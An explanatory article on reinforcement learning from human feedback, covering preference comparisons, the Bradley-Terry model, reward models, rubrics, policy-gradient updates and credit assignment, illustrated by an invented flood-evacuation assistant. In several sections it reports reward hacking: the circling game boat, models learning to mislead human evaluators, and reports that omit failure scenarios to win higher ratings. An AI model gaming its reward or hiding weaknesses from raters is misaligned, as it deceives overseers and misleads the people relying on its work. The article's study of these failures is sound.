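# Reinforcement learning from human judgement on open-ended goals

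## What does it mean to train a system on human judgement?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward that rates what it did, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. In many of the field's best-known successes, a program could compute the reward from the score of a video game or the winner of a board game. Researchers have also trained systems on rewards based on people's opinions of the result. The best-known version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped produce ChatGPT and many of the assistants that followed it.

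Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose on or off from a temperature reading. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards heating a cold room because that choice has earned more reward. Each complete attempt is called a trial (papers often say "rollout" or "trajectory"), and the resulting change to the policy is called an update.

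A language model fits the same scheme with some alterations. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text or action. It starts with what it has already learned from a large body of text, rather than with random behaviour, and in the standard set-up it receives one reward for the whole answer. If x is the task, y the result and r(x, y) the reward, training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of r(x, y). What the model learns to do therefore depends heavily on where r comes from.

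### Fixed scores and open-ended goals

For some tasks a program can supply r, either by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Researchers call such rewards verifiable, and Lambert counts them among the main areas of innovation in current training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, finds that training on them works where ground-truth answers exist but fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks, where no program can check whether an answer is correct.

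A computable score does not guarantee the right behaviour either. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recall a well-known case in which a boat in a video game collected reward by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target. The program counted the points correctly, but the points were a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

An open-ended goal is one for which no agreed formula or automatic test measures success, so someone has to judge the result. One example is writing a good evacuation plan. A town could try to score plans with a formula, such as the number of people who get out within six hours, but a plan could then score well by making the residents who take longest to move wait until last. The town could add terms for those residents, for the hospital and for false alarms, but it would still have to decide how many minutes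 of delay one false alarm is worth, and it could not tell when the formula was complete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple reward function often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what the person wanted, so the paper's method has people judge the behaviour instead.

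### The loop in five steps

Consider an invented example. A river town has an assistant, built on a language model, that can run flood scenarios in a simulator. A panel of twelve residents and officials judges its work. Training goes round a loop:

1. Task: the town asks for an evacuation plan for its lower districts, with a two-page report that explains it.
2. Trial: the assistant runs forty flood scenarios with different rainfall and at different hours, tries several routes, and settles on a plan.
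3. Report: the assistant writes the two pages. The panel sees these and nothing else, neither the forty runs nor the plans that the assistant dropped.
4. Judgement: the assistant has made more than one attempt, so the panel gets two reports side by side and has twenty minutes to choose the better one.
5. Update: a learning algorithm changes the policy so that the behaviour behind the preferred report becomes more likely. The next task starts from the changed policy.

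The panel judges the trial as a whole. Its members don't say whether scenario 17 was well chosen or whether the assistant gave up on the eastern road too early. The algorithm has to work out which actions led to the result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) counts this as an advantage, because the evaluator only has to assess outcomes. The disadvantage is that the update tends to strengthen whatever steps came before a well-liked report, including ones the panel would have objected to had it seen them.

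Twelve people cannot read every report, either. Christiano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would be far too expensive to have people watch. They therefore trained a second model, a reward model, to predict the human judgements, and used its predictions as the reward. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and learned from the predicted reward, people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

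A real study closely resembles the example of the invented town. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked on systems that search documents and write long analytical reports. For each of more than 5,000 research questions, they generated candidate reports, discarded those with evident factual errors or disordered citations, and kept the best two. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared the pairs. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

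Lv and colleagues used these choices to train a model that writes scoring criteria for any question, and a language model then scored new reports against the criteria. The experts had finished their work before training of the report-writing systems began. The team checked the criteria against expert choices they had held back. But they measured the report-writing systems' improvement on a benchmark scored by language models, which is weaker evidence that the experts would have preferred the new reports.

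### Intended reward, human rating and proxy reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "reward". The intended reward is the score a trial would get from evaluators who knew everything relevant and had time to think. In the town, that would be a panel that had studied all forty scenarios, walked the routes and learned that the care home has no vehicles of its own. The human rating is the judgement real evaluators give, here after twenty minutes with two pages. The proxy reward is the number the algorithm uses in training, usually a prediction of the human rating.

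Each of these can part company with the next. Suppose the town gets three reports, scored here from 0 to 10 with invented numbers:

| Report | Intended reward | Human rating | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: two routes; names the two scenarios in which the plan fails | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B: one route over the north bridge; omits the two scenarios in which the bridge floods | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C: the same plan as B, with more headings, a map and a confident summary | 4 | 5 | 8 |

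The panel prefers B to A because A lists some weaknesses and B appears to have none. With full information it would have chosen A, so the gap between the human rating and the intended reward comes from what the panel does not know. The panel finds C padded and boring. But the reports it liked in earlier rounds often had maps and summaries, so the reward model has learned to predict high ratings for these features and ranks C first. This error is in the prediction of the panel's judgement, and giving the panel more time would not fix it. The algorithm uses only the reward model's scores in the last column, so it pushes the policy towards C.

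The gaps tend to add up because a reward model learns from people's ratings, including their mistakes. Wen and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people under time pressure take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve of flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A model that predicts their ratings can learn the same biases.

They measured this in their own programming experiment. In a pilot study, they found that evaluators often checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. They therefore set the proxy reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. This proxy correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness, which they measured with the full set of tests, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The proxy predicted the verdicts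 better than correctness did partly because it left out checks that evaluators also leave out.

Wen and colleagues could compute the intended reward because they chose tasks with known answers. Nobody can do this for an evacuation plan, which may not even have a single correct score. *RLHF Deciphered*, an analysis from 2024, calls the ideal score behind people's feedback the "oracular reward" and warns that it may be neither accessible nor learnable. Common practice is to average the preferences of everyone who gave feedback and to assume that a person would always give the same result the same score. In the town, a family on the riverbank and the official who pays for the buses might still disagree about the plan after a year of study. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences should count. The intended reward is therefore best treated as an idealisation.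 It lets one say that report B fooled the panel, but it does not settle disputes among well-informed people.

The intended reward can't be measured directly, and a rise in the proxy reward is weak evidence of progress. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) explains that training optimizes the proxy score itself, so a rise does not show whether the policy improved or only learned the judge's quirks. The researchers had two language models from other families, neither of which had supplied the reward, rescore the results. This helps detect gains that depend on one judge's quirks, but it does less to catch errors that all the judges share.

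### Why train on judgements at all?

People can often recognise a good result that they could not specify. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. The training took 900 human comparisons of video clips and less than an hour. This was a favourable case because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and a clip shows everything that matters about a backflip.

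Comparing two written answers is also often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun observe in a 2026 statistical survey of RLHF. In an example they take from a public collection of human feedback, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The evaluator preferred the second, longer answer and did not have to write anything. The choice alone does not show whether the name or the cautious advice decided it, so a reward model trained on that choice may reward the wrong one.

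Leike and colleagues state the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They compare this to the puzzle of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. They also list exceptions. A bare yes-or-no answer is about as hard to judge as to give, and unaided people cannot directly evaluate work that is extremely technical or whose effects come late. An evacuation plan falls partly under the last exception, because the flood that would test it may be decades away. The panel can recognise a clear and sensible report more easily than a plan that will work.

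### Where the loop can go wrong

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's problems by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the training of the policy. In the town, the feedback can be wrong because of what the evaluator sees. If the two pages leave out the flooded bridge, even a careful reader may not find out about it. The reward model can also introduce errors, because it has to turn twelve people's choices into a single number. Report C shows how that number can be wrong even when the panel judges correctly.

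The result also depends on how hard the algorithm optimises. A few updates may just make the reports clearer, but many more may teach the policy to produce whatever the reward model overrates, a problem known as overoptimisation. The evaluators' judgements may also change during training. Leike and colleagues cite studies in which the rewards people gave depended on how the system was currently behaving. For example, a panel that has read two hundred polished reports may come to expect a map and a summary, and mark down a plain page that it would have accepted in the first week.

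## How does a judgement become a number?

The flood panel expresses a preference when it picks one evacuation report over another, but the training algorithm needs a numerical reward. Someone has to decide what to ask the panel for, such as a choice, a score or written remarks, and how to turn the answers into a reward that also applies to reports the panel never reads.

### Why people usually compare

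The obvious way to turn a judgement into a number is to ask for a score, but a judge can also be asked to choose between two items. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments on a variety of tasks that single scores were often much noisier than single comparisons. When the comparisons were consistent enough, they gave more accurate estimates than the scores did. The paper also points out that a score carries more information than a choice. A rating on a fine scale can take a hundred values, while a choice between two items has only two outcomes, and scores can be converted into comparisons but not the other way round.

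People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65 on the same five-point scale. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. One annotator's 4 may therefore reflect less enthusiasm than another's 3. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both items at once. When annotators compared items, their individual rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. This improvement is modest, and annotators also differed in how they made comparisons. Some never declared a tie, and one did so for 26% of pairs.

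### The Bradley-Terry model

A single choice does not show how much better the winner was. Many choices together can show it, if people disagree more often about items that are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, makes this precise. It assumes that each report has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

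P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Suppose four evaluators compare plans A and B, and three prefer A. The model fits best when it predicts that share, so 1 / (1 + e^−d) = 3/4, where d is A's reward minus B's. Rearranging gives e^d = 3, so d = ln 3, or about 1.10.

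The votes determine only d, the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit the votes perfectly, and so do 101.10 and 100, because adding a constant to both leaves d unchanged. So we can't tell from comparisons alone whether either plan is any good. A panel choosing between two useless plans produces the same kind of data as one choosing between two excellent plans. Liu, Shi and Sun advise fixing the zero point by convention, or reading the rewards only as a ranking. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

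Reward differences also add up. If three in four people prefer A to B, and three in four prefer B to C, the model gives A a reward 2.20 higher than C's and predicts that nine in ten would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it relies on an assumption that can fail. A panel's majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that.

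The choice of pairs to compare also affects accuracy. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) works out how accurately anyone can recover the hidden values of d items from n comparisons. If the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the total squared error is proportional to d²/n. If people compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n.

### Fitting the reward model

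So far each report has had its own reward. A reward model has to score reports that no one has judged, so it must compute the reward from the text. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the usual construction: engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add a part that produces a single number. They then show it pairs that people have judged and adjust it to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the choices. For each judgement the loss is

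−ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(other))))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. For the four evaluators above, the average loss is lowest at a difference of ln 3:

| Reward difference, A minus B | Predicted share preferring A | Average loss over the four votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.562 |
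| 2 | 88% | 0.627 |

In the simplest version, the language model turns a task and an answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 in one common 7-billion-parameter model), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. The weights are fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the lists for the two answers being compared. A few thousand judgements can therefore produce a score for any report. Report C in the earlier example came out on top because fitting had raised the weights on whichever numbers track the presence of maps.

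If all four evaluators prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, which keeps the differences finite. They also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, since people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. Under that assumption, a three-to-one vote implies a difference of 1.25 instead of 1.10, and a single vote can no longer add more than about 3 to the loss.

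### Learning from short clips

Researchers had trained systems on human preferences before 2017, mostly in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues then made the method work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. They hired contractors and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For each pair of clips, the contractor could choose one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The team counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that contractors declined to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

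The team first used tasks with a known score, which they hid from the system and used to check the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the system close to the level it reached by training on the real score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In one game the system never got past the first level on human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the same learning algorithm did better with human feedback than with the game's own score, because contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. The simulated robot's backflip showed that the method could also work where no score existed.

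Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per second, so the team used the shortest clips that people could understand without spending most of their time working out the situation. An evacuation plan has no equivalent of a two-second clip, because a reader may need to read all of it before any part makes sense.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training and never updating the reward model. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on for ever. The comparisons in this test came from a program with access to the true score, so human error cannot explain the result. The early clips did not cover the situations that the policy reached later, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal. Refitting the reward model during training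 largely avoids this.

### Marking moments within one trial

Comparing two trials works best when both attempt the same task from the same starting point. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) had no such pairs in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their simulated house, a person spent five minutes giving an agent whatever instructions came to mind, such as counting the bananas in the pantry, fetching two tissue rolls or building a tower. No two sessions were alike, so it would have made little sense to ask which went better.

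The team instead had raters watch a recording of one session and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into the wrong room earned a negative one. The team collected 5.1 million marks from some 365,000 sessions, or about 14 per session.

To turn the marks into a reward, Abramson and colleagues compared each session with itself. A positive mark between two moments counted as a preference for the later moment, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. They left out pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the remaining pairs gave a value U for every moment, a running estimate of how well the session had gone so far. The reward for each step was the change in this value:

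r_t = U(x_(t+1)) − U(x_t)

Suppose U is 0 when the person asks for the duck, 1.2 once the agent picks it up, 0.5 after the agent drops it, and 2.0 when the duck is on the shelf. The rewards are +1.2, −0.7 and +1.5, which add up to 2.0, the total rise in U. If each drop returns U to its value before the pick-up, the agent gains nothing overall by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck. Nothing cancelled the points earned by the boat that circled the same target. The team also tried using a model's direct predictions of the marks as rewards, but agents trained that way did significantly worse.

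The agents first learned by imitating recordings of people, then by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. In live tests, people judged 89% of the final agent's interactions successful, which was 92 or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). On a simple test of placing one object next to another, imitation had stopped improving results, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

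Agents trained on programmed rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks, but raters scored them poorly on 162 requests taken from real sessions. The marks covered whatever people had asked for, not just the tasks that someone had written down.

The gains were larger for movement than for speech. Abramson and colleagues also warn that every mark counts the same and that people find it easiest to judge what is happening right now. An agent may therefore learn to avoid a step that often looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, someone watching the flood assistant might mark down an hour spent on a rare night-time flood, even though that scenario could determine the plan.

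### Single ratings and written criticism

Developers still use scores because they take little work to produce and apply to one answer at a time. HelpSteer2, a public collection of human judgements, derives its preferences by subtracting one answer's overall score from the other's. Developers can also have a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 and use the rating directly as a reward, without training a separate reward model.

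A score or a choice does not include the reason for it. A panel member who writes that the plan leaves out the care home gives the developer something to act on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such remarks in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* to train a judge, a language model that criticises two answers before it names the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge only for naming the answer that people preferred, and with two options it can easily do that for the wrong reasons. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge called both answers factually correct and chose the better-organised one. The human evaluator had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

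Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticism with 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%, and a smaller model trained specifically as a judge with 44%. But correct answers to mathematics problems almost never came with invalid reasoning, because it is hard to guess the right number among so many possible ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave the judge no reward for a wrong choice, a reward of 1 for a correct one, and a bonus if its main criticisms matched those of the human evaluator. Another language model measured the match. Two small judges trained this way did better than the same models trained on choices alone. The evidence for the matching method is thin, because the team checked it on only 49 labelled examples. The model they adopted was right on 86% of them. Human criticism is expensive to collect, so they trained a further model to predict the bonus for pairs without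 it. Training on reasons improves the judge, but a policy trained on the judge's verdicts still receives only a number.

### Rubrics

A rubric keeps more of the reasons by writing them down as criteria before anyone judges the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, with a reference answer to guide it. A second language model then checks each criterion, and the reward is

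(total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls" (common errors to avoid) 0.9. Take an invented rubric for the flood plan:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the scenarios in which the plan fails | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Avoids claiming that the plan always works | 0.9 | yes | no |
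| Gives a second route | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Includes a map | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The rubric reverses the reward model's ranking, since a map can no longer make up for the missing scenarios. But the rubric can only reward what its author thought of. The list doesn't mention the care home, so a plan that leaves it out loses no points.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings. A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the rating model see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and rubrics written without a reference gave 32.0%.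 Rubrics written with a reference reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Much of the gain therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, which also helps without a rubric.

There is also reason for caution about the HealthBench result, because HealthBench is scored with rubrics and the same model supplied the training rewards and scored the test. The 7% relative gain on a multiple-choice science test is smaller but more convincing. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. The best-performing version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score out of ten, instead of using the weighted sum.

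*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to long research reports. Its 8-billion-parameter model searches the web and scientific papers and writes an answer with citations. Before training, a language model runs a search on each question and writes criteria based on the results. During training, that language model compares several reports from the model being trained and adds criteria for strengths the list missed and for faults that have begun to appear. One such fault was copying source text word for word, which made the citations look more precise. The team dropped any criterion on which all the reports scored the same because, like the constant in the Bradley-Terry model, it adds equally to every score and so doesn't affect the differences between them.

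Across four tests of long answers, the average score rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. In a shorter run from a slightly different starting point, using one general rubric for every question barely changed the score (from 54.7 to 54.8), while using rubrics based on a search raised it to 56.7. Adding criteria during training raised the score by up to 2 more points. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not always mean a higher test score.

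People play only a small part in this loop. Language models wrote the training criteria and scored the reports, while people mostly contributed by writing or checking the rubrics used in the tests. Experts had a more direct influence in the study by Lv and colleagues, where the model that wrote the criteria received a reward of +1 when its rubric ranked the experts' preferred report higher and −1 otherwise.

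*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics as useful even when a program can check the final answer, because they can penalise a solution that reaches the correct answer by spurious steps.

### Strength of preference and disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If all twelve panel members slightly prefer the report with the tidier layout, the fitted difference is very large. If they split eight to four over whether the care home should leave first, the difference is only ln 2, about 0.69, even if lives depend on the answer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) tries to measure strength of preference by asking evaluators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The payments are hypothetical, though the paper cites research that stated and real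 payments tend to be fairly similar. A wealthy evaluator can still name larger sums than a poor one.

Asking for "much better" or "slightly better" is simpler. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared some pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then left the slight preferences out of their tests. If every choice were equally uncertain, 68% agreement would mean that people pick the answer they usually prefer about 80% of the time, and even a perfect reward model could not predict a single choice more often than that. The sample is small, but it shows that part of the noise in the data comes from people disagreeing with themselves.

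Annotators also disagree with each other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured their agreement in two collections of human judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a clear preference, so indifference does not explain the split.

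Written criteria may help annotators agree. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators used rubrics to choose between records of agents at work, and they agreed with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86. But language models had already labelled these pairs, and the researchers had kept only the pairs on which a second check confirmed the first. Some of the agreement may therefore come from removing difficult cases. Two people who apply the same criteria can also agree even if both would have preferred different criteria.

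Pooling votes hides whether panel members disagree with each other or are each unsure. If nine members always prefer plan A and the three who live on the riverbank always prefer plan B, the fitted difference between the plans is ln 3. It is also ln 3 if all twelve are unsure and each picks A three times in four. In the first case the minority may have a good reason, such as a route that floods at their end of town, but the model treats their votes as noise around a shared opinion. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. It adds that methods designed to account for several groups can have a similar fault if they still choose one answer as the target when several were acceptable.

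## How does the number change the next trial?

The training algorithm uses the single number assigned to each report to change the policy. In a language model, this means adjusting the billions of weights that set the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). Most developers use a policy gradient method. The first of these, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and today's algorithms keep its basic idea. The model produces several outputs, and the algorithm makes the ones that scored better more likely.

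### Four reports and one update

Suppose the flood assistant makes four attempts at the same task, and the reward model gives the four reports scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5. Subtracting it from each score gives the report's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the report did than the assistant's usual attempt. Many algorithms then divide by the standard deviation of the group, here 2.24, so that every group has the same spread:

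| Score | Advantage (score minus 5) | Divided by 2.24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −3 | −1.34 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 6 | +1 | +0.45 |
| 8 | +3 | +1.34 |

For each report, the algorithm calculates the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that exact text more probable. This direction is the gradient. The algorithm multiplies it by the report's advantage, adds up the four results and moves the weights a small step:

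change in weights = step size × sum over reports of (advantage × gradient of ln π(report))

Here π(report) is the probability that the policy gives to the whole report. A positive advantage makes the report's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The assistant then writes new reports with the changed weights.

Without the subtraction, all four scores would be positive, and the update would push up the probability of even the report that scored 2. Over many updates the better reports would still become more likely, because probabilities must add up to 1 and stronger pushes toward the better reports make the others less likely. Subtracting the mean makes each update much less noisy without changing the average direction of the updates.

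Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, but this does no harm because the subtraction cancels any constant added to every score. Scores of 102, 104, 106 and 108 give the same advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. Scores of 5.02, 5.04, 5.06 and 5.08 also become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so a trivial difference moves the weights as much as a large one. Cursor, a software company, left the division out for this reason when training a programming agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every attempt in a group solved the problem equally well, dividing would have massively magnified small differences in behaviour. Cursor also dropped a step that averages the update over the length of each trial. With that step, each token of a bad 4,000-token report gets one tenth of the push that a token of an equally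 bad 400-token report gets, which favours long bad reports over short ones.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate the usual score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the mean of the group, as above. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard choice in early large-scale RLHF, trains another model to predict the score. PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides a token's new probability by its probability when the assistant wrote the report, and once this ratio passes a set limit in the rewarded direction, the token stops contributing to the update. This keeps any one batch from changing the policy too much, which matters because four reports are weak evidence.

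### One score for everything in a trial

The report that scored 8 has an advantage of +1.34, which applies to every token in it. The update therefore reinforces the report's choice of route, its confident tone and its omissions. If the assistant went from the route to the timetable without covering the scenario of a flooded bridge, the update makes the timetable heading more likely at that point and a paragraph about the flooded bridge less likely.

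The algorithm can still learn which choices matter, because the same choices turn up in other trials. Suppose the four reports differed as follows (the example is invented):

| Choice | Scores of the reports that made it | Sum of their advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident tone | 6 and 8 | +1.79 |
| Leaves out the flooded bridge | 4 and 8 | +0.89 |
| Gives a second route | 2 and 8 | 0 |
| Mentions the care home | 2 and 4 | −1.79 |

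If each choice had its own weight, the last column would be exactly the push on that weight. In a real network the choices share weights, so a push on one choice also affects others. After this update the assistant is more likely to sound confident and less likely to mention the care home, although mentioning it may have had nothing to do with the low scores.

More trials correct that sort of accident. If the panel doesn't care whether a report mentions the care home, reports that do will land above and below the mean about equally often over thousands of groups, and the pushes will cancel. But if the panel really does rate confident reports higher, the push towards a confident tone will remain, because more trials don't correct the evaluators' consistent mistakes.

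### Why long trials make it harder

*RLHF Deciphered* points out that a reward that arrives only at the end makes learning harder and increases the number of trials it takes.

The problem grows with the length of the trial. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, puts a simple mathematical answer at about 500 tokens and a hard competition problem at up to 30,000 or more. An agent that uses tools may take between 10 and more than 100 turns and several hundred thousand tokens. In one software-engineering set-up, trials averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes one wrong call at turn 3 and dozens of correct ones afterwards, a single final score penalises them all equally.

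A single score for a whole trial gives little information about any one decision. Suppose a trial contains 64 independent decisions, and each adds one point to the score or subtracts one. Each decision then accounts for only 1/64 of the variation in scores, and the effects of the other 63 are noise when an algorithm estimates whether that decision was good. Real decisions depend on each other, which can make the estimate harder. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, notes that a reward at the end tends to give the last step too much credit or important earlier decisions too little.

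Even in long trials, an agent can learn useful habits from a single final score, given enough trials. Cursor's agent summarises its own progress when it runs out of room for text, then continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the agent produces, including the summaries, so summaries that lose critical information become less likely. Cursor found that training the summaries this way consistently led to fewer errors than shortening the text with a separate prompt.

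### Judging the steps

The clearest way to find out what a step contributed is to go back to the moment before it, try something else, run both versions to the end and compare the scores. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect, provided that everything else about the situation is restored and both versions continue under the same rules. The town could do this in its simulator by returning to the point where the assistant gave up on the eastern road, but the panel would have to judge another finished report for every step tested. Reading the log takes less work but can't replace the experiment. Zhang constructs two hypothetical worlds where the same action helps in one and does harm in the other, yet the records are identical because they leave out something that affected both the action and the result.

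For questions with known answers, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found a substitute that takes fewer resources. They trained agents to search a collection of documents for facts that required several linked searches. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model measured how probable the correct answer was, given everything the agent had found so far. A call that halved the remaining gap to certainty earned a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, however large the gap was. Reducing the gap from 5.1 to 5.0 earned only 0.02. Like the rewards that Abramson and colleagues computed from changes in a running estimate, these rewards add up to the total progress, so useless extra searches earn nothing.

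There was one complication, because a search often returns only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore gave each call a share of the progress made by the next two. They added these step rewards to the usual advantage for a correct final answer, and compared the result with GRPO on the final answer alone:

| Model | Before training | Final answer only | With step rewards |
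| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| 30 billion parameters | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

The figures are average scores over four search benchmarks. Both versions used the same data, tools and final reward, so the comparison is fair. However, the team warns that it ran each of its controlled experiments with variants of the method only once. Those experiments also showed that step rewards can be overdone. As the team gave step rewards more weight, the smaller model's score on one benchmark rose from 33.6 to 35.6 and then fell to 31.1. Spreading the credit over too many later calls lowered it to 28.9, below the 30.0 from training on the final answer alone.

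An evacuation plan has no known answer whose probability a model could track, so someone or something has to judge the steps. *TRCA* (2026) uses rubrics for this. Step scores become the main source of learning when every attempt in a group fails, because the final scores are then identical and every advantage computed from them is zero. But each step score is another judgement that can be wrong. Zhang treats such judges as proxies until someone has checked them against what happens when a step changes. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between whole-trial credit, which is coarse, and step comparisons, which are finer but noisier. Its method mixes the two according to how improbable the model's own output was at each step.

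### Written feedback

Wang and colleagues used written criticism to train a judge, but such criticism can also be given directly to the system being trained. Cursor did this with its next model, Composer 2.5, because it had become hard to tell which actions were responsible for a reward computed over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that when the agent made an incorrect tool call, the team added text suggesting better tools to its context. The agent still received rewards.

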